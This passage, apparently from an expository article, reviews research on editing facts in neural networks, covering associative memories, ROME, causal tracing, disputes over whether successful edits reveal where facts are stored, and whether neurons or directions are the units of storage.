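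The same is nearly true of ROME. A user who records each rank-one change can subtract one later, but the edits made after it will no longer be exact, because ROME computed their residuals with the deleted edit in place. TANSAR's entries are independent, so deleting one removes only its contribution, including the crosstalk it caused.

Crosstalk is still the main difficulty, as it was for Kohonen. Abdulla and colleagues prove that, if the values are orthogonal and of length one, a memory whose keys have $d$ numbers can hold at most $d(1+\varepsilon^2)$ pairs while keeping the average squared crosstalk below $\varepsilon^2$. With 1,024 numbers per key and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limit is 1,280 pairs, but the memory held 257 with random keys and only 58 when keys on related topics resembled one another. Subtracting the average key from every key raised the 58 to 101.

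The program therefore reads only part of the memory at a time. It arranges the facts in a graph, finds chains of facts that could answer a question, discards any chain containing a fact that an edit has replaced, and reads the entries on the best remaining chain. In a test with about 3,000 invented facts and 450 edits, it answered 99.5% of questions that required two to four steps, compared with 1.3% when it read the whole memory at once. Discarding chains with replaced facts reduced the share of answers that contradicted an edit from 25.1% to 0.5%.

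This result comes more from the register than from the matrix. Abdulla and colleagues also tried a modern Hopfield memory, which stores every pair separately and gives most weight to the closest keys. When they left the replaced facts in, 22% to 24% of its answers contradicted the edits at its better settings. When they deleted those facts, it answered every question correctly, which was slightly better than TANSAR.

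The questions came from a synthetic graph with simulated inputs, and no real language model wrote the answers. In actual use, the original network would still contain the old fact and would fall back on it whenever the memory returned no answer. A separate memory is a good way to keep edits removable, but it does not change the rule that the network itself applies, which was the aim of the 2020 method.

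Some language models write a memory of this kind as they process text. Linear attention adds a value-times-key matrix for each token, so its memory has the same crosstalk as the 1972 version. *Variational Linear Attention* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) stores only the difference between each value and what the memory already returns for its key. It writes this difference along $A_tk_t$, where $A_t$ is the inverse of a running sum much like $C$. The sum uses learned projections of the keys rather than the keys themselves, and a standard formula updates the inverse at each token without recomputing it. With 32-dimensional keys, recall was nearly perfect at 24 stored pairs, compared with 7.4% for ordinary linear attention, but fell to 62% at 32 pairs, the most that such a memory can hold exactly.

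## Does a successful edit show where a concept is stored?

When changing one layer's weights changes a concept wherever it appears, it is natural to conclude that the layer stored the concept. Meng and colleagues reasoned this way about language models, taking the success of their edits as a sign that they understood where and how a model stores facts.

An edit can succeed in a layer that contributed nothing to the original answer. Suppose a model is asked where the Space Needle is. Its three layers add 0, 5 and 0 to a running sum, and it answers "Seattle" if the total is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. Changing the second layer's contribution to −3 changes the answer to "Paris", but so does changing the third layer's contribution to −8. We need evidence from the unedited model to find out where the original answer came from.

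### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for such evidence by running GPT-2 XL three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, they record the vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model is likely to give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they use the same noisy input but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and let the remaining layers continue from there.

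The effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If noise cuts the probability from 90% to 5%, and restoring one clean vector raises it to 45%, the effect is 40 percentage points. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows which states have the largest effects.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model predicts the next word from there. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLPs' outputs at the subject's last token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 when they restored only the attention outputs.

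The vector after layer 15 is a running sum of everything the earlier layers added. Restoring it shows that the information is present by then, but not which layer supplied it. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored vectors while keeping the later MLPs' outputs at that token corrupted. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. The early vectors evidently matter because the middle MLPs process them. This is the best evidence in the paper that those MLPs help produce the answer.

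### Where edits work best

Meng and colleagues then tried ROME, their rank-one edit, at different combinations of layer and token. It worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token. Edits carried over best to reworded prompts at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the tracing results peaked. Edits at earlier or later tokens either failed on reworded prompts or also affected other subjects.

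This agreement is some evidence about where the fact is stored, since tracing involves no editing. But the result about tokens has a simpler explanation, which is that "Needle" is the first token whose key can identify the whole name. The key at "Space" can't distinguish the Space Needle from the Space Shuttle, and the key at "downtown" depends on the question's wording. An edit should therefore work best at "Needle" regardless of where the model stores the original fact.

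The agreement about layers is also less precise than it looks, because it is between two averages that each rise and then fall over the same 48 layers.

### Predicting edits one fact at a time

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts the success of individual edits. They took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success by

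$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it. For the same fact and layer, they calculated the share of the lost probability that tracing restored, using windows of five neighbouring layers.

In GPT-J, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to change there, though they should be if tracing finds the layer to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet the edits worked.

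The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%. This comparison somewhat overstates the case against tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little for tracing to predict. The result for reworded prompts is more informative, because the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance there and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

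Perhaps inserting a false fact is the wrong test, and knowing where a fact is would help more with erasing or strengthening it. Hase and colleagues tried five editing problems with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table uses the Autonomous University of Madrid as an example:

| Problem | Goal of the edit | Variance explained by layer alone (ROME) | Most that tracing adds, any method |
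|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noisy prompt produced | 29.4% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" despite noise on the name | 42.2% | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has little practical use. Hase and colleagues designed it to resemble tracing as closely as possible, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 points. They found the same pattern when they looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

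### How both results can be true

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether differences between facts matter once the layer is known. An invented example with three facts shows how the answers can differ:

| Fact | Tracing effect, middle layer | Tracing effect, late layer | Edit success, middle layer | Edit success, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
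| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

On average, the middle layer has both the larger tracing effect and the more successful edits. But within each layer, the tracing effect doesn't predict how well an edit works, and for fact C it is larger in the layer where the edit works less well. The averages can therefore help in choosing one layer for all edits, but always editing the middle layer works better than using tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

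Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so, and that an edit to another layer can override what those layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, we shouldn't expect tracing to identify the best layer to edit for a particular fact. The two groups differ on how surprising this would be. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that swapping a transformer's layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do serious damage.

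Even on average, tracing effects don't always match editing results. In the diffusion language models that Park and Jo edited, the rank correlation between the two across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Edits to Dream kept working in later layers, where the tracing effects had fallen. Two other ways of locating facts gave nearly the same ranking of layers as tracing did, so the mismatch in Dream is probably not specific to tracing. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

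The wording of the prompt can also change the result. In a demonstration in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) with one fact about the Eiffel Tower, the peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". In a model that reads from left to right, every layer does the same computation at "Tower" in both prompts, because the words up to that point are identical. Unless the difference in peaks is noise, it must come from how the model uses the output of that computation at later words.

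### Overriding, producing and remembering

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a layer can override a behaviour, that it normally produces the behaviour, and that its weights are a least-squares memory.

A successful edit is direct evidence that a layer can override a behaviour, but weak evidence for anything more. Wang and Veitch (2025) found this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studied a method for making a language model more truthful. The method adds vectors to the outputs of 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. It chooses the heads whose activity best separates true answers from false ones. Adding vectors at these heads worked far better than at 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the model represents truthfulness in the chosen heads.

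However, the method computed its vectors by a simple rule. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best change they could find for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and about as well as a change to every attention layer. The advantage of the chosen heads had therefore come mostly from the rule. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on its own, none of which was good at separating true answers from false ones. These single-head edits were not strictly local, because the strength of the added vector could depend on every head in the same layer.

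Removing a behaviour doesn't show where the network stored it either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined language models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Similarly, after the edit that removed watermarks from the church generator, the edited layer may have stopped producing the text or started cancelling it. The hat edit can't show where the generator stored hats on horses, because the generator had never drawn any.

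Testing whether a layer normally produces a behaviour requires intervening in the original network. In the three-layer example, setting the second layer's contribution to zero removes what made the network answer "Seattle", while doing the same to the third changes nothing. Tracing and the frozen-MLP test provide this kind of evidence for facts, and *GAN Dissection* provided it for objects by switching units off. But several layers may contribute to the same answer, and when one is removed, another may compensate. The isolated-patch test checks only whether features can draw something without their neighbours.

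A successful edit can't confirm that the weights are a least-squares memory, because the update formula works for any weights, including random ones. So ROME's edits can't confirm that an MLP is a linear associative memory, though Meng and colleagues present the method as a test of that idea. Bau and colleagues assume the same of image generators, and that assumption also remains untested.

### Neurons or directions

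If a layer does store associations, it isn't obvious what the separate entries are. For Meng and colleagues, a key is the whole pattern of activity that enters the MLP's second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat each neuron as a memory of its own. A neuron here is a single entry $k_i$ of that pattern. If $w_i$ is column $i$ of the matrix $W$, then

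$$Wk = \sum_i k_i w_i.$$

In Geva and colleagues' terms, neuron $i$'s key is the row of weights in the first matrix that determines which inputs activate it, and its value is $w_i$, the vector it adds to the output. Both descriptions of the layer are exact, so we can't choose between them by algebra, but they lead to different edits. ROME adds $\Lambda d_i$ to every column $i$, whereas someone who treats each neuron as a separate memory would change only a few columns.

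Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the pattern was often just a shared last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, it was more often a topic, such as television shows.

They also checked how often the word that a neuron's value favoured most was the next word in the text that activated that neuron most strongly. In the top layers this happened up to 3.5% of the time, against 0.0004% by chance. That is far too often to be a coincidence, but most neurons don't have such a simple role.

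The same experiments suggest that a single neuron rarely determines what a layer contributes. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top-scoring word for the layer's total output was not the top-scoring word for any individual neuron.

Meng and colleagues also tested Knowledge Neurons, an editor that selects a few neurons and changes their columns. After its edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the original in 28.7% of CounterFact cases, compared with 22.2% before editing and 100% with ROME. This result doesn't support the idea that a fact is stored in a few neurons, although the method may have chosen the wrong neurons.

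In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued against the view of many researchers that neurons mix unrelated concepts, which would make neurons poor units of storage. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimates that about 90% of these units in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls the audits behind this estimate preliminary, and the number depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job.

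The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A neuron may be easy to describe even if a prediction depends on a great many neurons.

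The work most relevant to editing facts is Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

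One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron is easy to understand, but changing its column of weights so that it adds "Luke" would alter both facts. A direction across many neurons can separate the two facts, because other neurons respond differently to the Gospel and the software. A neuron can therefore be a meaningful part of a memory without storing a particular fact.

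By the update formula, neuron $i$ accounts for a fraction $d_ik_i/(d^Tk)$ of ROME's change at the edited key. If a few neurons with related meanings accounted for most of the change in a typical edit, a fact might be stored in a small group of neurons, and Knowledge Neurons may have failed because it chose the wrong ones. If the change came from thousands of neurons, the direction would describe the edit more usefully, even if the individual neurons were readable.
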